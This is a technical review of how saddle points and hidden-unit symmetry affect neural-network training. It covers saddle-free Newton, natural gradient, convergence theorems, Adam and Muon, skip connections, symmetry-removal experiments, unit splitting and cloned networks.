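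Baskerville and colleagues (2021) tested the random-matrix theory more directly in *Applicability of Random Matrix Theory in Deep Learning*. Across several architectures and data sets, they found that the local statistics of the eigenvalues, such as the gaps between neighbouring ones, agree very well with those of a Gaussian random matrix. The overall distribution does not match, as it has a large group of eigenvalues at zero and a few that are far larger than the rest. The predicted link between index and loss depends on the overall distribution, which determines how many eigenvalues are negative, so the agreement in local statistics does little to support the prediction.

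Fully connected and convolutional networks also have more upward curvature than a centred semicircle would give them, at least within a certain range of distances from the origin. *The Goldilocks Zone* reports unusually many positive eigenvalues in that range, measured on random low-dimensional slices through the loss surface for MNIST and CIFAR-10, with both ReLU and tanh units. The full space may still have downward curvature, because a random slice mixes all the directions and a few very large positive eigenvalues can hide many small negative ones.

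### Whether stalled training is near a saddle

The direction of the gradient can help distinguish a saddle from other causes of slow training. On the saddle x² − c·y², gradient descent shrinks x quickly, after which the gradient points almost entirely along y, the direction of downward curvature. In a gradient-flat region, the gradient lies along directions of zero curvature. In a narrow valley, a step slightly too long carries the weights from one steep side to the other. Most of the gradient then lies along directions of strong upward curvature, while the loss falls slowly along the valley floor.

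Measurements during the training of classifiers look most like the third case. *Emergent properties of the local geometry of neural loss landscapes* (Fort and colleagues, 2019) summarises observations that the loss curves strongly upward in as many directions as there are classes, and that the gradient lies largely within those directions. With ten classes, the gradient would lie mostly within about ten directions, even in a network with many thousands of weights. If this also holds when training stalls, a saddle is not the most obvious explanation for the delay. But the observations concern training in general, and a plateau caused by nearly identical hidden units could be a brief exception.

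Dauphin and colleagues present plateaus in their training runs as evidence of saddles. In a deep autoencoder trained on full-size MNIST images, gradient descent stalled, and the error fell again after they switched to an optimiser designed to escape saddles. Frye and colleagues point out that this second optimiser also appears to have stopped where the gradient norm was still about 1, only ten times smaller than during training. They think it had probably reached a gradient-flat region, or at least a place where enough of the gradient lay in flat directions to slow it down.

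## Comparisons of optimisers near saddles

If saddles account for much of training time, an optimiser designed to leave them quickly should train networks faster. Dauphin and colleagues tested this with a method they call saddle-free Newton. Their results are hard to interpret because a method that escapes saddles faster usually also moves faster along narrow valleys.

### One step near a saddle

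Near a critical point, the loss along an eigenvector of the Hessian with eigenvalue λ changes by about ½λv², where v is the distance from the critical point. The slope is λv. Gradient descent multiplies the slope by the learning rate and moves the other way. Newton's method divides the slope by λ instead, and saddle-free Newton divides it by the absolute value of λ. The table gives the change in v for two eigenvectors when v = 1 along both:

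| Method | Eigenvalue 5 | Eigenvalue −0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| gradient descent, learning rate 0.1 | −0.5 | +0.001 |
| Newton's method | −1 | −1 |
| saddle-free Newton | −1 | +1 |

Where the curvature is −0.01, gradient descent increases v by only 0.1 per cent per step, so v takes about 13,800 steps to grow a millionfold. Saddle-free Newton doubles v at each step and needs 20 steps. A higher learning rate helps gradient descent only a little, because above 0.4 it becomes unstable along the steep direction, and at 0.4 it still needs about 3,500 steps.

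Newton's method takes large steps, but dividing by a negative eigenvalue reverses the step along the corresponding eigenvector. The method therefore moves uphill in that direction and lands on the saddle.

Practical versions of Newton's method avoid this by damping, which adds a constant to every eigenvalue to make them all positive. The most negative eigenvalue determines how large the constant must be. If the Hessian also has an eigenvalue of −1, the constant must exceed 1, and with a constant of 2 the step along the −0.01 direction shrinks to +0.005.

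Others had suggested using the absolute values of the Hessian's eigenvalues, but Dauphin and colleagues gave a justification that also applies away from critical points. They choose the step that most reduces a linear approximation of the loss, while limiting how much the linear and quadratic approximations can differ. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, the difference is ½|λ| times the squared length of the step, so the method can take longer steps in directions where the curvature is small, whether upward or downward.

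The exact method needs the full Hessian, which has a trillion entries for a network with a million weights. For larger networks, Dauphin and colleagues therefore restricted the method to a few hundred directions, chosen by a procedure that tends to find those whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value. This can leave out the directions that curve gently downward, along which gradient descent is slowest.

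### Networks trained with saddle-free Newton

Dauphin and colleagues first trained networks with one hidden layer on MNIST and CIFAR-10 images reduced to 10 × 10 pixels. These networks were small enough for them to compute every update exactly. They compared saddle-free Newton with damped Newton and with stochastic gradient descent, whose settings they chose by random search. In the smallest networks, all three methods reached similar training errors. As the networks grew, damped Newton and stochastic gradient descent levelled off at much higher errors than saddle-free Newton reached. With saddle-free Newton, the most negative eigenvalue of the Hessian also moved closer to zero.

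The larger test was an autoencoder with seven hidden layers, trained on full-size MNIST images. Stochastic gradient descent stalled at a mean squared error of 1.0. Saddle-free Newton, restricted to 500 directions, continued from there and reduced the error to 0.57. The best earlier result was 0.69, from Hessian-free optimisation. Gradient descent also stalled on a recurrent network, which processes a sequence one element at a time. This network had 120 hidden units and was trained to predict the next character of English text. Its error dropped markedly after the switch to saddle-free Newton, and the final network's Hessian had fewer negative eigenvalues than that of the network gradient descent had produced.

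These results would also make sense if the networks had been in a valley. If the eigenvalue of −0.01 in the example were +0.01, the critical point would be a minimum. Gradient descent would then reduce v by 0.1 per cent per step and again need about 13,800 steps for a millionfold change, while saddle-free Newton would need one. Gradient descent is slow here because of ill-conditioning, a large ratio between the greatest and smallest curvatures (500 in this case). Dauphin and colleagues include such a mismatch in their definition of a plateau.

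The comparison with damped Newton comes closer to isolating the effect of negative curvature, since both methods rescale the gradient. But damping also slows progress along directions of gentle upward curvature. With a damping constant of 2, a step along the +0.01 direction covers only half a per cent of the distance to the minimum. The same objection applies to the recurrent network, where a damped Newton method made little progress after gradient descent had stalled. A cleaner test would keep saddle-free Newton's steps along directions that curve upward and omit its steps along those that curve downward. If training then slowed to the pace of gradient descent, negative curvature would be the likely cause of the delay.

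Hessian-free optimisation set the autoencoder's earlier record of 0.69, which also weakens the case for saddles. Its curvature matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so the method cannot use downward curvature to choose its steps. The small-network comparison also ignores the much greater computation each saddle-free step needs, because it measures progress by passes through the data.

### Natural gradient and similar units

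Natural gradient descent is a more specific remedy for plateaus that come from similar hidden units. It measures the length of a step by how much the step changes the network's output rather than its weights. It does this by multiplying the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix. For squared loss, this matrix is proportional to the average of s·sᵀ, the part of the Hessian that never has negative eigenvalues.

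When the incoming weights of two units differ by a small amount d, the slopes of the output and the loss along d are both proportional to d. The Fisher matrix contains the square of the output's slope, which is proportional to d². Natural gradient descent divides the slope of the loss by this term, which gives a speed proportional to 1/d, so the units separate faster the more alike they are.

Inoue and colleagues derived this for soft committee machines with two units. If λ is now the small angle between the student's weight vectors and κ the angle between the teacher's, natural gradient descent with a small learning rate η gives

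dλ/dα = 2η·tan²(κ/2)/λ,

where α is again the number of examples per input dimension. Integrating this shows that λ² grows in proportion to α. For small κ, the student's angle reaches half the teacher's after about 1/(4η) examples per input dimension, whatever the value of κ and however small λ was at the start. This explains why they saw almost no plateau even when the teacher's units were nearly the same.

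Rattray, Saad and Amari (1998), in *Natural gradient descent for on-line learning*, had already solved the dynamics of natural gradient descent for two-layer networks. A longer account by Rattray and Saad, *Analysis of Natural Gradient Descent for Multilayer Neural Networks*, compares it with gradient descent when each uses its best learning rate. At these rates, natural gradient descent still has a plateau, caused by the noise of single examples, but it is shorter than the plateau in gradient descent. The time to escape grows as K² with the number of hidden units K, compared with K^(8/3) for gradient descent. Going from 10 to 100 units therefore multiplies the escape time by 100 instead of 464.

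Rattray and Saad also trained a two-unit student on teachers with one, two and three units. Gradient descent performed much the same with all three. Natural gradient descent had no obvious plateau with the one-unit teacher, and its performance depended more on how hard the task was. They conclude that the symmetry of the student's own weights is what limits gradient descent's performance. This is good evidence that symmetry slows training in soft committee machines, because the loss surface was the same for both methods. It also shows that saddles and ill-conditioning can be compatible explanations for slow training. When two units have nearly identical weights, separating them barely changes the output, and natural gradient descent works by correcting for this low sensitivity.

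Both analyses assume that the Fisher matrix is known exactly, which requires knowing the distribution of the inputs. Mizutani and Dreyfus, in *An analysis on negative curvature induced by singularity in multi-layer neural-network learning*, raise the more basic objection that the Fisher matrix has no inverse when two units coincide. Close to such points, the method's step can be almost perpendicular to the gradient, and training can then stop at a point that is not critical. The matrix also omits the part of the Hessian that contains all the negative curvature, and this part can dominate when errors are large. Mizutani and Dreyfus prove that when two units share their incoming weights, the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue under mild conditions, and they recommend directly following the corresponding direction of negative curvature.

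One of their examples has three input pairs: (1, 0) and (0, 1), which should give 1, and (0.5, 0.5), which should give 0. If each hidden unit starts with equal weights for its two inputs, the network gives the same output for all three pairs, because each pair adds up to 1. Gradient descent keeps the weights equal, so it can never solve the task. A direction of negative curvature, perpendicular to the gradient, leads straight to a solution, with the error falling all the way. The symmetry here is between inputs, not hidden units, and a random start would normally break it.

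### Guarantees for gradient descent

Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues (2016) prove in *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* that gradient descent from a random start converges to any given strict saddle with probability zero. The proof doesn't assume a particular network, but it requires a step size below 1/L, where L is an upper limit on the curvature of the loss.

Near a strict saddle, the points from which gradient descent converges to it lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the whole space, so the surface has zero volume. For x² − c·y², this surface is the line y = 0. With a step size below 1/L, every step is reversible, and the set of points that reach the surface after any number of steps also has zero volume.

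The result extends to all saddles together if there are countably many of them. This excludes the lines of critical points that copied units create, because a line contains uncountably many points, and uncountably many events of probability zero can together have positive probability. *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers* (2016) proves the result for saddles that are not isolated. The proof also applies to some functions with unbounded curvature, which matters because the curvature of even ½(1 − ab)² grows without limit as the weights grow.

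None of this limits how long the escape takes. *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points* (Du, Lee and colleagues, 2017) constructs a smooth function on which gradient descent passes near d saddles in a row, where d is the number of variables. At each saddle, one variable grows and lets the descent escape, while the variable needed for the next escape shrinks. The descent therefore arrives closer to the next saddle and takes longer to leave it. If the downward curvature is proportional to γ and the upward curvature to L, each saddle multiplies the total time by at least (L + γ)/γ. In this construction, the factor is about 3.7, so passing ten saddles takes at least 136,000 times as long as passing one. *A Realistic Example in 2 Dimension that Gradient Descent Takes Exponential Time* (Zuo, 2020) shows that exponential delays can occur with only two variables.

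The linear networks that learn one direction after another behave differently, because their weights along the weaker directions also grow while the networks are still near the origin. Du and colleagues acknowledge that gradient descent can still perform well on functions with special structure.

### What added noise changes

Random noise prevents the delays from building up. *How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently* (Jin, Ge and colleagues, 2017) analyses a version of gradient descent that moves the weights a small random distance whenever the gradient is small and it has not done so recently. The starting points from which gradient descent gets stuck near a saddle form a thin band, and a random move is very unlikely to end inside it. On the function that Du and colleagues constructed, this method spent about the same time at every saddle.

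The number of steps depends on the number of weights d only through a factor of about (log d)⁴. Going from a thousand weights to a million multiplies this factor by 16. In an earlier guarantee for noisy gradient descent, the number of steps grew at least as fast as d⁴, so the same increase in weights would multiply it by at least a trillion.

The method aims for a point where the gradient's norm is at most ε and no eigenvalue of the Hessian is below −√(ρε), where ρ limits how fast the curvature can change. With ρ = 1 and ε = 0.0001, the eigenvalue limit is −0.01. The saddles that replace poor minima in wider ReLU students have a negative eigenvalue of about −0.0075, so they would count as successes. Ruling out gentler saddles requires a smaller ε, and the number of steps grows as 1/ε². *On Nonconvex Optimization for Machine Learning* (2019) gives a rate of 1/ε⁴ when the gradients come from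 random samples of the data.

Stochastic gradient descent gets noise from randomly sampling examples, but Lee and colleagues point out that this noise often lacks the substantial variance in every direction that the earlier proofs require. For example, it never separates identical hidden units and barely separates nearly identical ones. The method of Jin and colleagues separates both by adding a random change to each weight.

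### Where the guarantees fail

All these theorems rely on a saddle having a negative eigenvalue. The function x² + y³ has a degenerate saddle at the origin, with eigenvalues 2 and 0. Gradient flow converges to this saddle from every starting point with positive y, which is half of all starting points, even though the loss falls without limit as y decreases below zero. Saddle-free Newton does no better from these points, since it halves y at every step. On x² − y⁴, it increases y by a third at each step. It would take 48 steps to move y from one millionth to 1, whereas gradient flow needs 125 billion time units. However, the method needs damping for numerical stability, and damping removes much of this advantage where the curvature is close to zero.

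Added noise can also help at degenerate saddles. On x² − y⁴, a random move to y = 0.01 reduces the remaining escape time to about 1,250 time units. But the theory of Jin and colleagues does not guarantee an escape, because a critical point whose lowest eigenvalue is zero already meets their conditions for stopping.

Networks have such saddles. In 1989, Blum described a line of supposed local minima in a network for exclusive-or. Mizutani and Dreyfus report that later work used higher derivatives to show that these points are all saddles. With targets between 0 and 1, the Hessian on this line has no negative eigenvalue, so a method that looks for negative curvature there finds none. For deep linear networks, *Convergence of gradient descent for learning linear neural networks* (2021) applies the theorem on strict saddles and obtains a weaker conclusion. Under its conditions, gradient descent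 almost always converges to the best solution of some rank, which may be lower than the rank the network could reach. In the chain of three weights, the origin is the best solution of rank zero, so this result does not rule out convergence there. ReLU networks violate another assumption of the theorem because their loss has kinks.

### Straight lines through the loss surface

In *Qualitatively characterizing neural network optimization problems*, Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe (2014) gave the strongest early evidence against the importance of saddles. They trained seven models, including fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, and computed the loss along the straight line from the initial weights to the final ones. In most of the models, the loss fell smoothly along the whole line, apart from a flat stretch near the start. A convolutional network had a low barrier near its initial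 weights, and one generative model had a poor local minimum on the line, but training had gone around it.

Goodfellow and colleagues also looked closely at the first hundredth of the line in a ReLU network, where breaking symmetry might have caused difficulties, and found none. In other experiments they followed the actual path of training. Some paths bent around obstacles such as a ravine, but they found no evidence that saddles or local minima had slowed training. They suggested that the main difficulties are ill-conditioning and noisy gradients.

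The loss along a straight line from the starting weights to the solution is a weak test for saddles, as their smallest example shows. The network has loss ½(1 − ab)² and is trained from small weights. On the line from a = b = 0.001 to the solution a = b = 1, the loss falls throughout, reaching 0.49 after a tenth of the way and 0.28 halfway. Yet the line starts next to a saddle, and gradient flow from the same point takes 5.8 time units before ab reaches even 0.1. The falling loss shows that no barrier lies on the line between the start and the solution, but not how long training takes to reach the solution.

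Later work narrowed the original finding. Frankle (2020), in *Revisiting "Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems"*, confirmed it on MNIST but not for larger convolutional networks. In two networks trained on CIFAR-10, the loss on test images stayed near its initial value for most of the line, and in one trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, it did so almost to the end. When Frankle started the line from weights slightly later in training, barriers appeared. In the CIFAR-10 networks, they appeared after about 16 of 62,560 steps and disappeared after a few thousand. *Analyzing Monotonic Linear Interpolation in Neural Network Loss Landscapes* (2021) reports that the loss also falls steadily along lines from initial weights to solutions that training did not reach from those weights, so the steady fall is a property of the loss surface more than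 of the path that training takes.

The measurements along the training path are therefore the more relevant evidence from Goodfellow and colleagues. They fit the later observation that gradients lie mostly along directions of strong upward curvature, as in a narrow valley. But all seven models were chosen because they performed well, and Goodfellow and colleagues warn that gradient descent may succeed only where there are no obstacles.

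### Adam and Muon

Few people now train large networks with plain gradient descent. Adam, long the standard optimiser, divides the recent average gradient of each weight by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. Muon, which has spread quickly because it trains faster, treats each layer's update as a matrix. It keeps the matrix's singular directions but sets all its non-zero singular values to about 1. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) study how this affects the order in which networks learn.

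Their theory uses a simplified version of Muon without momentum. In a linear network with one hidden layer and small initial weights, this Muon learns all directions at the same speed, whereas gradient descent learns them one after another. Near the saddle at the origin, the gradient is tiny but the update is still full size, so there is no plateau. A direction of strength s is fully learned after a time proportional to √s, so the weakest direction finishes first.

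The earlier example, with strengths of 3, 2 and 1, shows what changes. If both layers' weights start near zero and grow at rate 1, the network multiplies every unfinished direction by t² at time t:

| Loss | Strengths learned by gradient descent | Strengths learned by simplified Muon |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 3, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 0.5 | 3, 2, 0 | 2, 2, 1 |
| 0 | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |

In this example, the two methods produce networks that compute quite different functions at the same loss. The first two rows are saddles for gradient descent, but simplified Muon passes through the same losses without slowing down. Dragutinović and colleagues derive a similar difference for linear attention, where gradient descent learns one head at a time and simplified Muon learns all heads together.

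Muon should also separate hidden units that are nearly alike, although it cannot separate identical ones. Suppose the gradients for the incoming weights of two units are (1, 0.001) and (1, −0.001). Setting both singular values of the gradient matrix to 1 gives updates of about (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), so the slight difference becomes as large as the part the units share. If both gradients are (1, 0), both updates are about (0.71, 0) and the units stay identical.

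Adam cannot break exact ties either, because identical units have identical gradient histories. Adam divides by the typical size of recent gradients, so it can enlarge very small gradients near a saddle, as Muon does. With small batches, that typical size includes gradient noise. If the noise is much larger than the average gradient, Adam's steps remain roughly proportional to that average, and the escape can be slow again. Dragutinović and colleagues' theory does not cover Adam, so there is less direct evidence on how Adam changes the order of learning.

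Skipping the saddles can make the final network worse. In one experiment, a linear network with a shared layer had to translate four items from any of seven input formats to any of seven output formats. Training covered only 14 of the 49 combinations. Networks trained with stochastic gradient descent and with simplified Muon both fitted these perfectly, but only the gradient descent network also translated the other 35 correctly. Its shared layer had a rank of about four, the smallest that the task allows, while the Muon network's shared layer had a considerably higher rank. A small transformer with standard softmax attention showed a similar difference when trained with the full version of Muon.

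Learning in stages does not always help. Dragutinović and colleagues trained networks on MNIST images with an added pixel whose position revealed the digit, then tested them on images without it. When the pixel was faint, the network trained with stochastic gradient descent recognised digits better than the one trained with Muon, because it relied on their shapes for longer. When the pixel was bright, the network trained with gradient descent learned to use the pixel first, and the one trained with Muon did better.

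Muon's speed on large language models is not yet evidence that saddles slow their training. Muon equalises the singular values of its updates, which also corrects ill-conditioning, and this could also explain its speed. The proof that Muon avoids saddles covers only a simplified version of the optimiser on linear networks and linear attention.

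## Experiments that remove or break the symmetry of hidden units

Altering the network so that its hidden units are no longer interchangeable tests the claim about symmetry more directly than changing the optimiser, which leaves the loss surface unchanged. If coinciding units cause much of the delay, training should then get faster. But most ways of making units distinguishable also change something else, such as the size of the gradients or the number of trainable weights, which complicates the test.

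### Skip connections

Orhan and Pitkow (2017), in *Skip Connections Eliminate Singularities*, argue that skip connections help deep networks partly by keeping hidden units distinct. With such a connection, unit i of a layer outputs ReLU(wᵢ·x) + xᵢ, where x is the vector of outputs from the layer below. Two units with the same incoming weights still have different outputs, because each adds a different component of x. A unit whose incoming weights are all zero still outputs xᵢ.

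Some symmetry remains, because reordering the units in the same way in every layer leaves the function unchanged. Two units can therefore still coincide if they do so in all layers at once. For 20 layers of 128 units, the number of equivalent orderings falls from (128!)²⁰ to 128!.

Orhan and Pitkow trained networks of this size on CIFAR-100. They compared plain networks, networks with skip connections between neighbouring layers, and "hyper-residual" networks, in which every layer also receives fixed connections from all earlier hidden layers. The plain networks learned most slowly and had the largest share of Hessian eigenvalues near zero. The hyper-residual networks learned fastest and had the smallest share, at least early in training. They also had the largest share of negative eigenvalues, and the plain networks had the smallest, so a high index during training does not mean that training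 is difficult.

These shares are estimates because the networks had about 700,000 weights, too many to calculate every eigenvalue. Orhan and Pitkow could calculate them all in networks with 4,852 weights, where those with skip connections again had fewer near-zero eigenvalues and more negative ones, and trained better.

They also compared networks that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training examples. Of 100 plain networks with 30 hidden layers, the ten that trained worst had smaller incoming weights, more similar units and more linear dependence between units than the ten that trained best. The pattern was the same on two other image data sets. Gradients vanished to a similar degree in all these networks at the start of training, so vanishing gradients cannot explain the difference. But the comparison does not show whether small weights and similar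 units caused the poor training, since units that have learned little may simply stay small and alike.

### Other ways in which skip connections help

Skip connections also keep gradients from shrinking as they pass back through the layers, and they can move a saddle that isn't caused by interchangeable units. In a linear chain of two weights with target 3, they change the loss from ½(3 − ab)² to ½(3 − (a + 1)(b + 1))². This moves the saddle from the origin to a = b = −1 and changes the slope along each weight at the origin from 0 to −2. Orhan and Pitkow derive this shift for linear networks in general and conclude that skip connections help such networks only by giving training a better starting point.

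To test whether the same was true of ReLU networks, they subtracted 1 from each unit's initial weight from its counterpart in the layer below, to cancel the skip connection at the start of training. Performance dropped only slightly, which they took as evidence that a better start is not the whole explanation. The cancellation is exact in a linear network, but with ReLU much of the skip connection's signal still gets through. If u is the weighted sum that a plain unit would receive and s is the non-negative value on the skip connection, the altered unit outputs ReLU(u − s) + s, which is the larger of u and s. A plain unit outputs the larger of u and 0. With u = 0.5 and s = 2, the altered unit outputs 2 and the plain unit outputs 0.5.

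In another experiment, Orhan and Pitkow trained networks without skip connections. They drew a random target for each unit's bias and penalised departures from it, which gives the units different thresholds. In 30-layer networks, averaged over 50 runs, this improved training accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, while an ordinary penalty that pulled every bias towards zero did not. At the start of training, gradients were almost the same as in plain networks, and just as small in the lower layers.

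With the best settings on CIFAR-10, the bias targets had a mean of 0.51 and a standard deviation of 0.96, so they differed a good deal between units. On CIFAR-100 the mean was 0.91 and the standard deviation only 0.03. Targets that close together hardly distinguish the units, so the benefit there probably came from positive biases, which keep ReLU units active, rather than from breaking the symmetry. A penalty that pulled every bias towards 0.91 would separate the two effects.

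The networks with bias targets still trained less well than those with skip connections. Adding one batch normalisation layer, which rescales the units' inputs to a standard mean and variance, removed much of the difference. Since this layer counteracts shrinking gradients, the result suggests that much of the advantage of skip connections comes from doing the same.

The most specific evidence comes from changing which signals the skip connections carry. Orhan and Pitkow replaced the usual one-to-one connections with a fixed random orthogonal matrix, which gives each unit its own mixture of the signals from the layer below, perpendicular to every other unit's. Training improved slightly, but it got worse as they reduced the number of different mixtures from 128 to one, as expected if distinct inputs keep the units different from one another.

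Gradients also shrank when there were fewer mixtures, so Orhan and Pitkow built more matrices whose mixtures overlapped but whose eigenvalues all had size 1. With these matrices, gradients no longer vanished, but training still got worse as overlap increased. This control is good but imperfect, because eigenvalues of size 1 don't guarantee that a matrix preserves lengths. The matrix with rows (1, 2) and (0, −1) has eigenvalues 1 and −1, yet it stretches one direction by a factor of 2.4 and shrinks another by the same factor. Overlapping mixtures therefore also make the problem less well conditioned. Orhan and Pitkow say that removing singularities is only one of the reasons skip connections work.

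### Networks with far fewer symmetries

*The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (Lim, Putterman and colleagues, 2024) presents two methods designed to remove the symmetries. The more effective one fixes a few randomly chosen incoming weights of each unit at random values throughout training. Each unit has a different pattern of fixed weights, so units can no longer be swapped. The other method replaces the activation function with one in which each unit's output also depends on a fixed random mixture of the other units' inputs.

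Residual networks (convolutional networks with skip connections) trained more slowly when some of their weights were fixed. Standard residual networks took an average of 11 passes through CIFAR-10 to reach 70 per cent training accuracy. Those with fixed weights took up to 72 passes, and training took longer the more weights Lim and colleagues fixed and the larger they made those weights. In a larger collection of small residual networks, the standard ones averaged 74.8 per cent training accuracy and those with fixed weights averaged 64.0 per cent.

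This counts against the idea that removing symmetry is enough to speed up training, but it does not show that symmetry is harmless, because the fixed weights are much larger than ordinary initial weights and the other weights have to compensate for them. Symmetry may also help. In a student–teacher task, an ordinary student unit can learn to match whichever teacher unit it most resembles at the start. Fixed weights partly determine in advance which student unit is best suited to match each teacher unit, so fewer solutions lie close to a random starting point.

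The loss surface between solutions did become simpler. Lim and colleagues trained pairs of networks from different starting weights, averaged the weights of each pair, and measured how far the loss of the averaged network on test data exceeded the mean loss of the two originals. They compared this barrier with the one that remains after Git Re-Basin, a method that reorders the units of one standard network to match the other:

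| Network | Standard | Standard, reordered to match | New activation function | Fixed weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| residual network, CIFAR-10 | 3.29 | 2.04 | 2.52 | 0.93 |
| the same, eight times wider | 2.64 | 0.51 | 1.49 | 0.03 |
| graph network, citation data | 1.48 | 0.27 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The barrier nearly vanished in the wide networks with fixed weights, although the trained networks were not unusually close together. Among the small residual networks, those with fixed weights were farther apart per weight than standard ones. Much of the barrier between ordinary solutions therefore seems to come from units that serve the same functions but are arranged in a different order.

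The modified networks were also more likely to show a steady fall in training loss along the straight line from their initial weights to their trained ones. The loss fell steadily in 26 per cent of 300 standard networks, in 87 per cent of those with the new activation function (excluding 24 that diverged in training), and in all 300 with fixed weights. Since fixing weights also slowed training, this is further evidence that a steady fall along this line is a poor predictor of training speed.

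Removing symmetries sped up the training of Bayesian networks, which learn a probability distribution over their weights. Lim and colleagues approximated this distribution with a single bell-shaped peak, which cannot represent the true distribution because that has a peak for every reordering of the units. Fully connected Bayesian networks with 16 layers reached 13.5 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 55.2 per cent when some weights were fixed to remove symmetries. Residual networks with 20 layers reached 82 per cent either way. The mismatch between one peak and many could explain the gains without any saddles.

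#### Exact and approximate symmetry

Lim and colleagues checked several other explanations. When they narrowed the standard networks to have as many trainable weights as the altered ones, the Bayesian results changed little. Changing how gradually the learning rate rose at the start of training did not affect the ranking of the barriers. They acknowledge that the large fixed weights could affect training in ways unrelated to symmetry.

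Giving each unit a different fixed bias also makes the units distinguishable, but the barrier stayed at 3.8 or more, no lower than in standard networks. By the paper's theorem, fixing weights at zero is enough to rule out any reordering of the units, but in practice the barriers fell only when the fixed weights were far larger than typical initial weights.

An exact symmetry can thus disappear while the loss surface keeps nearly the same shape. If two units differ by a fixed amount too small to matter to the output, exchanging them barely changes the loss, and the region where they nearly coincide is still almost flat. This also makes Orhan and Pitkow's bias experiment a weaker test of symmetry, although their networks could adjust the biases and Lim and colleagues measured barriers rather than speed.

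### Growing a network by splitting its units

Saddles created by copying units can also be useful. One can train a narrow network with little compute, copy some of its units, push the copies apart along a direction in which the loss curves downward, and continue training the wider network. Splitting steepest descent, a method from 2019, uses the direction that leaves the saddle fastest.

For a network with one hidden layer and one output, the matrix A₂ from Fukumizu and Amari's theorem gives a rule for splitting hidden units. If a unit is split into two copies that each get half its outgoing weight, and their incoming weights differ by δ, the loss changes by ⅛·δᵀA₂δ. The best units to split are therefore those whose A₂ has the most negative eigenvalue, and the copies should separate along the corresponding eigenvector. With an eigenvalue of −0.8 and a separation of 0.1, the loss falls by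 0.001, and ordinary training can then continue.

In *Saddle Hierarchy in Dense Associative Memory* (2025), Thériault and Tantari applied a variant of the method to a dense associative memory. Each hidden unit stores a prototype image and a set of class weights, and the model classifies an image mostly by the prototype it resembles most. They proved that copying a prototype and halving its class weights turns a stationary point of the smaller model into a stationary point of the larger one. The new point is a saddle if the model responds sharply enough to differences in resemblance.

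Ordinary training of this model already looks like repeated symmetry breaking. Thériault and Tantari plotted the paths of the prototypes during training on MNIST digits, and the paths formed a tree in which many prototypes travelled together before branching. At first every prototype belonged to class 7 or class 1, the two most common digits. Splitting starts with only a few prototypes, which avoids wasting computation on training hundreds that still resemble one another.

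The algorithm doubled the number of prototypes in each round until it neared the final size. After each doubling, it used second derivatives to leave the saddle, then returned to stochastic gradient descent. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), with ten random seeds for each size, the models reached about the same accuracy with and without splitting. Without splitting, training time was proportional to the final number of prototypes. With splitting, it stayed almost constant over wide ranges and jumped between 1,500 and 1,625 prototypes, where the algorithm needed another round. This growth is roughly logarithmic, but it may not continue to much larger models because the last round must train all the prototypes.

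Thériault and Tantari tuned the settings by hand to match accuracies, so the times are comparable. The result shows that starting narrow saves computation, but not how much of the benefit comes from leaving the saddle along the best direction. Random noise would also separate the copies and takes less computation to generate. They leave the comparison with random noise to future work. On Fashion-MNIST, wider models were barely more accurate than narrow ones, so there was less reason to grow the narrow ones.

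### Cloned networks

Copying units also allows a cleaner test of cause and effect. In *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World*, Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2025) trained a network, widened it with clones that left its function unchanged, and continued training. Every run had the same architecture, data and starting function, and differed only in how the clones were treated.

With stochastic gradient descent, the clones in fully connected networks stayed identical, so the wider network could still compute only what the original could. Adam did not separate them either. One step with random noise of 1 per cent of the gradient's size was enough to start an escape, and stronger noise generally made it faster. Dropout also led to an escape. In vision transformers, a small disturbance separated the clones, but the network did not move far from its starting manifold.

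The experiment shows that exact copies of hidden units can hinder training, and it has few of the confounds that affect experiments with skip connections or fixed weights. It is weaker evidence about ordinary training, which starts from random weights and so without exact copies.

Joudaki and colleagues also prove that units can be clones without having equal weights. Suppose two units in one layer both output h. If one unit in the next layer weights them 0.7 and 0.3, and another weights them 0.3 and 0.7, both receive h. If the weights leaving each of the first two units also have the same total, so that those units get the same error signal, the gradient is the same for all four weights and both pairs stay together under gradient descent. Comparing the units' outputs would find these clones even though their weight vectors differ.

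### When gradient noise pulls units together

Joudaki and colleagues cite *Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023), which found that the noise of stochastic gradient descent can pull a network toward parameter settings where hidden units are identical or inactive, even where the average gradient would push it away.

Training on one example at a time can merge two nearly identical units even when the average gradient separates them. Let d be the difference between the units. When d = 0, every example gives a zero gradient along d, so when d is small, each training step multiplies it by some factor. Suppose half of the examples multiply d by 1.5 and the other half by 0.6. The average factor is 1.05, so the average gradient separates the units. But one step of each kind multiplies d by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, and after 100 steps of each kind, d is about 38,000 times smaller. The average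 of d over many runs still grows because d becomes very large in a few of them, but in a typical run the units merge.

Which effect is stronger depends on the learning rate. At half the rate the factors are 1.25 and 0.8, whose product is exactly 1, and at lower rates the units separate. Larger batches also weaken the noise. Unlike this noise, the random noise that Joudaki and colleagues added to the gradients does not fade as d approaches zero, so it keeps disturbing the tie.

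In Fukumizu and Amari's simulations, noise eventually moved two units out of a stretch of minima by shifting outgoing weight from one unit to the other. Noise can therefore end a plateau in one network and keep units alike in another, depending on the curvature and the step size.

### Units that merge and later tasks

Merged units may do little harm if the task doesn't need more distinct units, but they can hinder learning when the task changes. Loss of plasticity is a decline in a network's ability to learn new things after long training, even if it still remembers the old ones. Joudaki and colleagues attribute it to two kinds of invariant manifold, those where some units are clones and those where some units are frozen because their activation function is flat on every input, as with inactive ReLU units.

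They suggest that successful training itself leads towards these manifolds. Late in training, a classifier's last hidden layer tends to represent all images of a class nearly the same way, which takes only a few independent features. This often helps on the current task, but it leaves fewer distinct units for the next one.

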